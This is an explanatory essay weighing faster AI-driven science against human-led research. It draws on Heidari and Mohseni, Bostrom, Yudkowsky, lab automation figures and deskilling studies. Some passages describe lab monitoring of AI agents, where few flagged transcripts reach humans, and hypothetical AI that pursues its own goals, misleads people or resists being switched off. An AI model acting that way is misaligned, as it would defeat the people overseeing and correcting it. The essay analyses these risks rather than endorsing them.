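# Should humans lead their own progress if AI could cure disease sooner? The trade-off between speed and human control

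## The two positions and the terms they use

AI systems now propose hypotheses, run analyses and write papers, and they may come to do all of this better than human researchers. People disagree about who should then lead scientific and technological progress. Some argue that humans should stay in charge of research even where AI could get results faster. Others reply that slower research delays cures, and that patients will die in the meantime.

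In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026), Carnegie Mellon researchers in machine learning and philosophy, assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They argue that people should lead research anyway, because science exists partly so that people can understand and govern their world. Their argument therefore still applies as AI improves. But their assumption also strengthens the first objection they consider, which is that if AI could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human-led research would let people die who could have been saved. They respond to this objection but admit that their replies don't eliminate the harm, since resources used to explain a treatment that already works can't be used to find a new one.

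The "cost of delay" here means the deaths and illness that an earlier treatment would have prevented. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a disease kills 50,000 people a year and a new drug would save half of them. If the drug arrives five years late, 125,000 people die whom it would have saved. Whether human leadership would cause that delay is a factual question, and the answer depends on laboratories, clinical trials and regulators as much as on AI.

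### Who does the research, and what gets built

People often treat two separate questions as one. The research question is who should do scientific work and who should direct it. The launch question is whether, or when, anyone should build AI systems that people may be unable to control.

Heidari and Mohseni address the question of who should direct research. They assume that AI is competent but leave open whether it is aligned, that is, whether it acts on human values. They would want people to direct research even if an AI could perfectly predict what everyone cares about. They take no position on whether anyone should build a machine that outthinks humanity.

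In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that for people alive today, launching superintelligence fairly soon is often better than waiting, even at a high risk of disaster. His main opponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. As Bostrom reads them, even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so the launch question is mostly about timing.

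In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and it treats a slowdown of the whole field as worth studying. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it is usually called pacing.

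People can answer the two questions independently. Someone could back the ban and still be happy to hand all of drug discovery to narrower AI tools that nobody fears, or favour an early launch but insist that human scientists keep up with whatever the machine finds. In practice, the positions are more closely linked. When Bostrom describes the cures that a launch might bring, he imagines "superintelligence guiding our science", which also sounds like an answer to the research question.

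The complaint that people will die waiting also carries different weight in the two questions, and may well succeed in one but fail in the other. Against Heidari and Mohseni, it concerns the cures that a more automated science would have reached sooner, weighed against a gradual loss of people's grasp of the science. Against the advocates of a ban, it concerns every disease at once, and ageing, but the risk to be weighed is the possible death of everyone.

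### Leading without doing

Human-led progress means progress in which people choose the goals, understand the results and can change course. AI-driven research means research in which AI systems generate, test and interpret ideas with little human involvement. A laboratory could use AI for nearly every task and still be human-led, but it would not be human-led if its scientists, even hundreds of them, only approved what the system had decided.

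Suppose an AI system searches thousands of molecules for a treatment for a fatal lung disease and picks one. In clinical trials, patients who take the drug live longer, but nobody knows why it works. Whether people are in control here depends on which of the three parts of control one has in mind.

Human understanding is the ability of a human community to explain, challenge and reproduce the results it relies on. No single scientist has to grasp everything, but somebody has to grasp each piece. Heidari and Mohseni divide it into comprehension (people can explain a claim, its assumptions and its limits), critical assessment (they can challenge the claim and, if need be, reject it) and capability retention (they can still do the work without depending on one particular AI system). The lung drug meets these criteria only in part. Pharmacologists can't explain it at all, but statisticians can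 still challenge it by checking the trial data to see whether the benefit holds for older patients. Chemists may be able to manufacture it unaided but not know how to alter the molecule if it stops working.

Human direction means that accountable people decide which questions matter and what findings mean. Heidari and Mohseni give institutions and the communities that research affects authority over its goals, priorities and uses, and give researchers authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. These roles overlap in places, such as in deciding how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences. In practice, they ask only for a named researcher who answers for each question pursued, can give reasons for it and has real authority to turn down the AI's proposal. Humans can keep full direction in the case of the lung drug. Patients and funders chose the disease,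 and a regulator decided that the extra years of life justified the side effects, all without needing to know the mechanism.

The power to correct is the practical ability to notice a mistake, stop, and reverse or replace a system. Heidari and Mohseni don't make it a separate part of their test. They treat it as a reason to care about understanding, arguing that a society that doesn't understand its tools can't diagnose their failures. They add that in the extreme, human survival depends on being able to "reconstruct, revise, or replace" the systems people rely on. The power to correct deserves separate treatment because people can have it without understanding, or understanding without it. A regulator can withdraw the lung drug once deaths show up in the safety data, even if no one knows what went wrong. Pharmacologists might also work out exactly what is wrong with a drug that its patients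 can no longer safely stop taking. A recall usually remains possible for an ordinary drug, but it might not for an AI system that could resist being switched off, which is why the launch question is largely about the power to correct.

Heidari and Mohseni also define two terms for cases like the lung drug. A verified finding is a result that people have checked as correct, for example by replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified one that people can also explain, defend and contest. Successful trials make the lung drug a verified finding but not an understood one. Similarly, doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. A newer example comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, many of them with proofs that a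 computer can check line by line. A proof can pass such a check before any human understands why the theorem holds.

The two sides disagree less about the lung drug than you would expect from their slogans, since both would let patients have it. Heidari and Mohseni would label it as not yet understood and have researchers work on explaining it. The two sides still disagree about how much effort that work deserves when the same effort might find another cure, and about whether research should keep producing findings of this kind faster than people can absorb them.

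### Terms for weighing lives against risk

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom says he doesn't define it precisely because his argument doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

Catastrophe risk is the probability that launching very advanced AI kills humanity or permanently disempowers it. Estimates of this risk don't always cover the same outcomes. Bostrom's simplest model, for example, counts only everyone's immediate death, so someone who worries mainly that humans will survive but lose control would have to enter a higher probability to account for that.

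On the person-affecting view, a choice matters only for its effects on people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. The impersonal view also includes effects on possible future people, even those whose existence depends on the choice. This difference greatly affects the case for delay. Suppose that waiting twenty years would make an AI launch much safer. Many people now alive would die during the wait, which weighs heavily against it on the person-affecting view. But the wait may be worthwhile on the impersonal view, because extinction would also prevent all the generations that might have followed, so a small cut in that risk can outweigh twenty years of late cures. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his timing paper and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. He notes that he found in 2003 that even very long delays can in theory be best on the impersonal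 view if they lower the risk of extinction.

Quality-adjusted life years weight each year of life by how good it is. If a year in full health counts as 1 and a year with severe lung disease counts as 0.5, six more years with the disease add three quality-adjusted life years, while six more years in full health add six. Bostrom uses the measure because he expects a successful launch to make lives better as well as longer.

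### How far research automation has come

The best-documented field is AI research itself, where experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for patients to recover. Most of the figures come from companies' measurements of their own staff and products. In *Research acceleration*, a post of 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. In the six months before the post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

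OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November gives newer figures for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. OpenAI cautions that part of the overall rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports.

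The part of the November update most relevant to who leads is about where research ideas came from. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to people. Researchers in the same area working on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. Staff working on later training and on safety monitoring still traced every idea they named to a person. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep this advantage for long. Others complained that the agents lack taste in research and produce low-quality work that needs close review.

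Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, measures the human share differently. It introduced its index in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the details. Anthropic went through internal work records and graded the work on the research group Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level Anthropic calls "leads", its model Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude worked at that level in under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and in 26% by August. It was fully autonomous in none of the work measured. In the terms of this dispute, "leads" is close to "does", since a person still sets the task and can stop it. It is less clear how closely a person can watch. In August, about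 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors screened every action and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

Anthropic gave extensive access to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Readers can't fully audit the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.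 METR also says that researchers on both sides remain quite uncertain how to interpret what they saw.

Even so, the estimate bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The launch question would then need an answer before most fields of science had settled the research question.

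## Why humans should lead even if AI does the work better

Heidari and Mohseni ask readers to imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, the structure of a protein that nobody has imaged, or a proof of a long-open conjecture. It doesn't explain why its answers are correct, and people may be unable to work that out for themselves. Heidari and Mohseni think most people would use the answers, and should. They worry about a society that relies on the oracle for everything, where nobody can explain why the vaccine works or carry on if the oracle disappears. People would also still have to decide what to ask it and what its answers mean for them.

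By 2022, Google DeepMind had released structures for more than 200 million proteins, predicted by its AI system AlphaFold. A 2026 journal editorial, *Editor's view*, calls such work "machine-inferred science" because there may be no rationale that a human scientist could follow.

The oracle's silence is a separate assumption, though. An AI that beats people at science, as Heidari and Mohseni assume, might also be a superb teacher, and they accept that people can gain real understanding with an AI's help. So the oracle is closer to a worst case than a forecast. If the machine can explain itself, human-led research loses less time. People still need time to learn, and their learning won't speed up as fast as the machine does.

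### From the aim of science to a test

Heidari and Mohseni argue that one aim science can't give up is a human understanding of the world that is collective, durable and directed at human ends.

They say "understanding" rather than "knowledge" because a reliable source can give you knowledge, but you have to understand it yourself. The philosopher Alexander Bird treats scientific progress as the accumulation of knowledge, so every correct answer from the oracle would count as progress. Heidari and Mohseni side with the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, who holds that science progresses when scientists grasp how to explain or predict more of the world. On his account, the oracle's answers are only potential progress until somebody can explain them. "Collective" means that people hold the understanding between them. "Durable" means that each generation of researchers passes the ability to explain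 and predict on to the next, so a well-kept archive isn't enough. Heidari and Mohseni include human ends because nobody can work out from the facts alone which facts are worth having.

This claim is weaker than it may look. Science also aims at prediction and cures, and Heidari and Mohseni allow that these aims can compete with understanding in a particular case. They deny only that these aims can replace understanding. Many people who welcome automation would agree. Jimenez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, tell researchers to embrace AI scientists, but they also call understanding nature the central aim of science and worry about people who generate papers without understanding them.

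This aim leads to a two-part test for handing a research task to AI. The understanding part requires that scientists, as a community, can still make sense of the results on their own, defend them and challenge them, and won't lose the skills needed to do so. The direction part requires that accountable people choose the questions and decide what the findings mean.

What an AI can take over depends largely on which part of a method gives researchers their understanding. In a systematic review, which gathers and combines the studies on a question, understanding comes mostly from the synthesis, so an AI can do the searching and screening. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the participants is the method, so sending an AI changes the research. Mathematicians can let a program check a proof they wrote because they already understand it. Researchers should keep the final judgement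 on what their results mean, because they come to understand them by interpreting them. An AI may fix a mislabelled axis, but if it fixes an error that changes the result, the researchers have to know what went wrong and why the fix is right.

The test can be applied to the paper itself. Heidari wrote the thesis and the first draft without AI. Anthropic's Claude later suggested the wording of the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. A review by ChatGPT led Mohseni to propose one of the paper's main arguments, that human direction is justified partly by collective self-determination. By the paper's standard, this is acceptable as long as the people who put their names to the idea can defend it without help.

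### Three reasons, and how long each lasts

Heidari and Mohseni argue that human understanding matters even if the oracle is always right, partly because understanding is an achievement worth having in itself, beyond the knowledge that comes with it.

The reception of AlphaFold is only weak evidence against this. Researchers all over the world adopted the system, and it earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 article on AI and genomics, points out that no ethics panel asked whether people should go on predicting protein structures themselves, and concludes that scientists "valued the result, not the process". That goes too far. Biologists usually want a protein's shape to help them understand something else, such as how a drug binds to it, so their willingness to give up one step is little evidence that they would give up the whole inquiry. Many of them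 also found it a bit disquieting that nobody had extracted general principles from the predictions, according to *Starting at Go*, an article that otherwise celebrates AlphaFold. The article compares the system to Kepler, whose laws predicted the orbits of the planets but showed their full power only once Newton had found the mechanics behind them.

The Kepler comparison instead supports the claim that understanding leads to further discoveries. If AI is better than people at all of science, it can make those discoveries too. The remaining reason for humans to lead is that understanding how things work is valuable in itself, and nobody in this debate has said how many months of delay that justifies.

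The next reason is practical. A community that understands what it relies on can anticipate, diagnose and correct failures. An AI that has been accurate so far might fail in a new field, or might be pursuing goals of its own, so Heidari and Mohseni want a check that doesn't depend entirely on the system being checked. This reason still applies if, as they assume, AI is more competent than people, because a competent system can still pursue the wrong goals.

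Their last reason is collective self-determination. A society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and people can't contest or correct what they don't understand. The direction part of the test rests on this reason, and the understanding part rests on the other two.

Heidari and Mohseni say that if researchers solved alignment and could prove it, the practical reason for humans to lead would matter less, but the other reasons would matter just as much. Somebody would still have to confirm that the AI is aligned without taking its word for it, so people would need to understand AI systems well even if they stopped trying to understand the rest of science.

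The claim that self-determination would keep its full weight is less convincing. Self-determination involves both choosing what to pursue and contesting what the AI reports. Choosing requires little science, since voters can decide to put dementia ahead of baldness without knowing any neurology. Contesting a factual report does require science, but it is less useful when the report is almost always right and nobody is trying to mislead you. Heidari and Mohseni could answer that people who can't assess what they hear are only choosing among options the AI has written for them. That is a fair reply, but its strength depends on how far the AI can be trusted to present the options honestly, which is again the question of alignment.

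The two parts of the test also require very different amounts of time and labor. Setting research priorities takes a legislature or funding body some months, and it can do most of this while research on the previous priorities continues. Keeping a whole scientific community able to explain and reproduce what AI discovers takes years of training and the working lives of many scientists. Once AI is reliable and demonstrably aligned, the main reason to maintain that ability is the value of understanding for its own sake.

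### Experts and oracles

People already rely on much that they don't understand. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. They and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, and one group spent about 60 more analysing a third of it. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions the results might require. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the community. He also argued that thinking for yourself can be irrational, because a layperson who insists on it ends up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than the experts have.

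His condition was that a chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence, but with the oracle it ends in a machine. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) considers this a serious gap. On the standard view, scientists must be able to trust one another, and they can trust only agents who are accountable for what they do. An opaque AI can't be accountable, and in her view its users can't take proper responsibility for workings they don't know.

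Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. He argues that scientists need convincing tests of the system's reliability for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy people who ran those tests properly, rather than trust in the system itself. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees with Koskinen that science needs trust between people but denies that this requires fully transparent AI. A 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber adds that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same way, and sometimes to themselves.

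Philosophers still disagree about what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, maintains that the principles are new, whereas Ortmann sees no new problem. *The epistemic cost of opacity* (2025) argues that in high-stakes medicine, opacity can undermine a doctor's knowledge even when the system is very accurate.

Heidari and Mohseni's objection stands even if they lose this argument, because they grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge. They object that a human expert's understanding stays within the community, where others can question the expert and hold her to account, whereas nobody has the understanding behind an oracle's answers. Ortmann shows why scientists may use opaque results, but not that they should be content with them.

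In Hardwig's account, a layperson may raise an objection but has to let the expert judge it, since only the expert knows enough to do so. If AI is better than every scientist, then every scientist is a layperson, and one who overrules the AI will usually be wrong. It is then unclear what the ability to contest the AI's claims is worth. Hardwig does list some good grounds for refusing to defer: the expert may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. These closely resemble what people fear from a misaligned AI. It therefore makes sense to contest an AI's findings while its aims are in doubt, but much less sense once those doubts are resolved.

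### AI as colleague and as proxy

Another way around the problem is to count AI systems as members of the scientific community, so that their understanding adds to the community's. Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out membership, because communities decide who belongs and who can be held responsible, and have changed both decisions before. At present an AI system stakes no reputation on its claims, and scientists can't sanction it as they would a person. If that changed, the wider community would have to decide how to share the direction of research with AI systems. But they say humans would still have to hold the understanding themselves, because otherwise it wouldn't serve human ends.

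That last step is doubtful. A surgeon's understanding serves a patient's ends well even though the patient doesn't share it. This is acceptable because the surgeon is competent, means well and has to answer for mistakes, and an AI might one day meet all of those conditions. Heidari and Mohseni would reply that the surgeon belongs to a human community that can check her work. That is true, but it is an argument for checks, which they agree are less necessary if people can verify that AI is aligned. The main remaining reason to favour human understanding over the AI's would then be that people value having it.

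Heidari and Mohseni have a better answer to the suggestion that a perfect AI, knowing everyone's values, should choose the research questions. Even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, its prediction wouldn't replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from citizens who deliberated and voted. Similarly, people form their research priorities partly by arguing about them, and a correct guess at where they would end up skips that argument. Heidari and Mohseni welcome an AI that proposes an agenda, but they want people to set the standards for judging it.

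The analogy works well for large decisions but badly for small ones. An election settles who will have power over people who voted the other way, so it matters that the losers had their say. Dividing money between malaria and dementia is similar, since some patients will lose out. But nobody needs a vote on which of two compounds a chemist should test next. Heidari and Mohseni accept this, and point out that communities, like legislatures, already save full deliberation for weighty matters.

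They also admit that scientists and funders now choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. They reasonably conclude that more people should take part in the deliberation, but until that happens, the choice may be between an AI that represents the public's preferences fairly well and a committee that doesn't. Since nobody elected the committee, the election analogy gives it no special authority.

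### Losses that science has already absorbed

Science has survived even though few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in such cases the understanding usually moved to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, whom anyone could still question. Older tools also took over single steps and left people to judge the result, while an AI can take over the whole research cycle, including the criticism through which people would have caught its errors.

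Their example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could, and mathematicians argued about whether this counted as a proof. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. An AI may produce a proof whose strategy no human understands.

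Experiments on skill loss provide some evidence about whether scientists will lose their understanding in this way. *Starting at Go* notes that X-rays transformed medicine long before quantum mechanics explained them. This history is encouraging because it shows that understanding can catch up even when use runs far ahead of it. But it caught up because physicists kept working on the problem.

The loss of understanding is still hard to measure. Heidari and Mohseni judge a practice by whether it moves the community towards or away from the ability to explain and contest its claims. Imagine a field that relies on 1,000 findings and understands 900 of them. Ten years later, with AI, it relies on 30,000 and understands 3,000. Its members understand over three times as much as before, but only a tenth of what they use, so whether understanding is being lost could depend on whether we measure the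 total or the share. The field is better off if understanding is valuable in itself, but it may be in much more danger if what matters is the ability to catch errors.

### Who the main characters are

People might hand over more than science to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a leading advocate of banning superintelligence, asked the broader question around the start of 2009 in a series of essays on what would make a very good future worth living in.

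In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health, and artificial superintelligences called Minds run everything important. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds are the main characters. He asks whether readers wouldn't rather have the same technology, health and freedom without any Minds above them. He isn't against greater intelligence, and would like existing people to grow into Minds themselves at a pace that suits them, then decide what sort of galaxy to make.

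An imagined opponent in the essay protests that nobody could remove the Minds and keep everything else. Yudkowsky answers that the opponent has just called the Minds a necessary evil. One reader defends the Minds more strongly in the comments, arguing that human societies tend to fall to people who want power and that the Culture needs its Minds to stop them. On this view, some human authorship is worth giving up because other humans would use it badly.

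*Free to Optimize* tries to define what it means to steer your own life. Suppose an AI is designed to make sure you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. Your work made no difference to your total, because if you had done nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. Now suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, and you still earn $999,750. You finish with $1,999,750. The AI has helped you far more and controlled you less, because every dollar you earned added to your total.

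An AI that announces the winner of an election has the same fault as the AI that gives you $250. Both produce an outcome that fits what people want but take away people's own role in bringing it about. Yudkowsky's tentative remedy is a world that runs on improved rules, stable and clear enough that people can learn them and use them for their own purposes. This is close to the human understanding that Heidari and Mohseni want science to protect, though he starts from a concern with how people live.

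In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines that Yudkowsky's worry has come true and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He asks what would give life meaning in this "post-instrumental" condition. According to Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, one possibility he raises is a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you personally to do something. Yudkowsky would probably be unimpressed, since he dismisses small roles given to people to make their lives meaningful when any Mind could do the job better. The gift avoids this objection only if the friend really needs you to do the task, rather than just needing it done.

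The writer Calum Chace doubts the premise, because every problem people have solved so far has revealed several new ones. But an AI that solved the old problems could be better at the new ones too, in which case people wouldn't be needed for those either.

### Healthy people's values and sick people's lives

These arguments about authorship are easier to accept if you are well. Yudkowsky's defence of human authorship, one of the best known, makes an exception for curing disease. His main question begins "If you already had the lifespan and the health", and he says that when people need rescue, you rescue them as fast as possible. The character in *Free to Optimize* who objects to the $250 says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI cured it.

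Societies already accept slower medical progress to protect certain values, most plainly when they refuse to experiment on people who haven't agreed to it. The best argument that the value healthy people place on governing themselves can justify making sick people wait longer for cures starts from this fact. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended accepting slower progress by calling progress an optional goal. According to Queensborough Community College's *Human Experimentation*, he considered slower progress more acceptable than the erosion of individual rights and dignity.

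Self-government also matters to people who are sick. Patients have an unusually large stake in who decides which diseases get attention and how much risk a treatment may carry, and people with rare diseases could do badly if they could no longer influence those decisions. Most healthy people will be ill one day too. Because they don't know when or with what, they might sensibly accept slightly later cures in return for a medical system that people can question and repair.

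The best argument against having humans lead is that Jonas's limits were meant to stop researchers from using one person's body for another person's benefit. An AI that finds a drug by itself uses nobody in this way, so patients who want the research to go ahead wouldn't violate any right of the healthy people who want it to wait. Jonas also made an exception for widespread medical emergencies, as Fethe (1993) notes in *Beyond voluntary consent*. The bargain in which everyone accepts later cures comes too late for people who are already dying. They would lose the rest of their lives, including whatever part they would have had in governing anything. A healthy person may refuse a drug that no human understands, but it is hard to see what entitles that person to refuse it for someone else.

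Heidari and Mohseni would let patients have a treatment that works before anyone can explain it. But they accept that some cures will arrive later because effort went into understanding previous ones. They say that their three reasons justify this delay, but they don't say how much delay each one can justify, and some can justify much more than others.

Delay to catch errors is the easiest to defend to a patient, because the patient would be the one taking a faulty drug. Delay for public deliberation is also defensible if it is short and patients take part. Delay so that humans can achieve the understanding themselves is much harder to defend to someone who will die in the meantime, and none of these writers offers a convincing defense. Heidari and Mohseni intend their argument to hold however good AI becomes, but where cures are at stake, it is strongest now, while AI systems still make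 mistakes and nobody can verify their goals.

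## Whether delegating research to AI weakens understanding and control

People can catch an AI's mistakes only if they keep the skills needed to spot them. The practical argument for human leadership depends on the assumption that people gradually lose those skills when AI does the work. Researchers have started to test this, though mostly on programmers, schoolchildren and doctors rather than scientists.

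### Learning with AI at hand

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior software engineers 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a Python code library that was new to all of them. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

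The gap was widest on debugging, or working out why code fails. People who supervise AI-written code need that skill more than they need to remember commands. Anthropic, which funded the research, warns that junior engineers who rely on AI may not develop the skills to check the AI's work.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four engineers handed over all the coding and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the people without AI. But these groups are tiny, and because the engineers chose how to work, the keener learners may simply have asked better questions.

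In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less when AI does the task, but doubts that the experiment is good evidence about speed. Half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code. Without them, the AI users were 25% faster. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, already an old model. He adds that people who learn less from each task might still learn more overall if they finish more tasks.

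The quiz scores allow a rough check of that last point. AI users scored about three quarters as high as the others, so they would have to finish a third more tasks in the same time to break even. Saving two minutes in 25 would let them finish only about 9% more. With Goedecke's figure of 25%, they might just break even, if learning adds up from task to task. Nobody knows whether it does, because the engineers took only one quiz, minutes after coding.

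*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in *PNAS*, reports a larger trial. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to protect learning. Once the AI was removed, the GPT Base students got grades 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The researchers wrote that the GPT Base students had used it as a "crutch".

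The safeguards largely prevented this harm, which is good evidence that the loss depends on how people set up the software. This fits what Shen and Tamkin saw among the engineers who asked for concepts. But many people hope AI tutoring will do more than prevent a loss, and the sessions covered only about 15% of one semester's curriculum. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) addresses the same problem in adults and reports that feedback on people's own thinking makes them hand less of it over to an AI assistant.

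### Experts who get used to AI

All these people were learning something new. Experts can also stop practising a skill they already have, and the best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it.

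In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI software was introduced with those done in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Zhou (2025) reviews these results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

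This comparison wasn't randomised, so something other than AI may explain the drop. The change in patients' sex doesn't explain it, because the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and that should have pushed detection up. However, the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation or an existing trend could be responsible. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

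A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between the first and last periods was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors stayed close to 28% throughout.

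This result is only partly reassuring. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that a loss as large as the Polish one persists after doctors stop using AI.

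Other studies also provide evidence against lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures among trainees who had learned with AI, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

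The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, a profession could recover its skills after giving up a faulty system. But when a system fails without warning, people have to rely on the skills they have at the time. The Polish study comes closer to measuring those skills.

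People can also fail to use a skill they have. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in *Radiology*, people reading mammograms tended to follow an AI's suggested category even when it was wrong. Medical AI has changed a lot since then, but a system that makes fewer errors could also make the people using it less watchful. Heidari and Mohseni cite the experiment when they advise researchers to interpret their results before asking an AI. They would give this advice even if the AI were always right, for the sake of the researchers' own understanding.

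### What scientists choose to study

Delegation might also affect human direction by changing which questions scientists ask. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to detect AI use from titles and abstracts, and it identified about 311,000 papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

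To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers. The list works like a map reference in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found the centre of the group, and measured how far away the most distant paper lay. In symbols, if $p_i$ is the position of paper $i$ and $c$ is the centre, the range is

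$$\max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert.$$

Researchers measured the range of a sample of papers that used AI, did the same with 1,000 papers that didn't, and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical range of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller.

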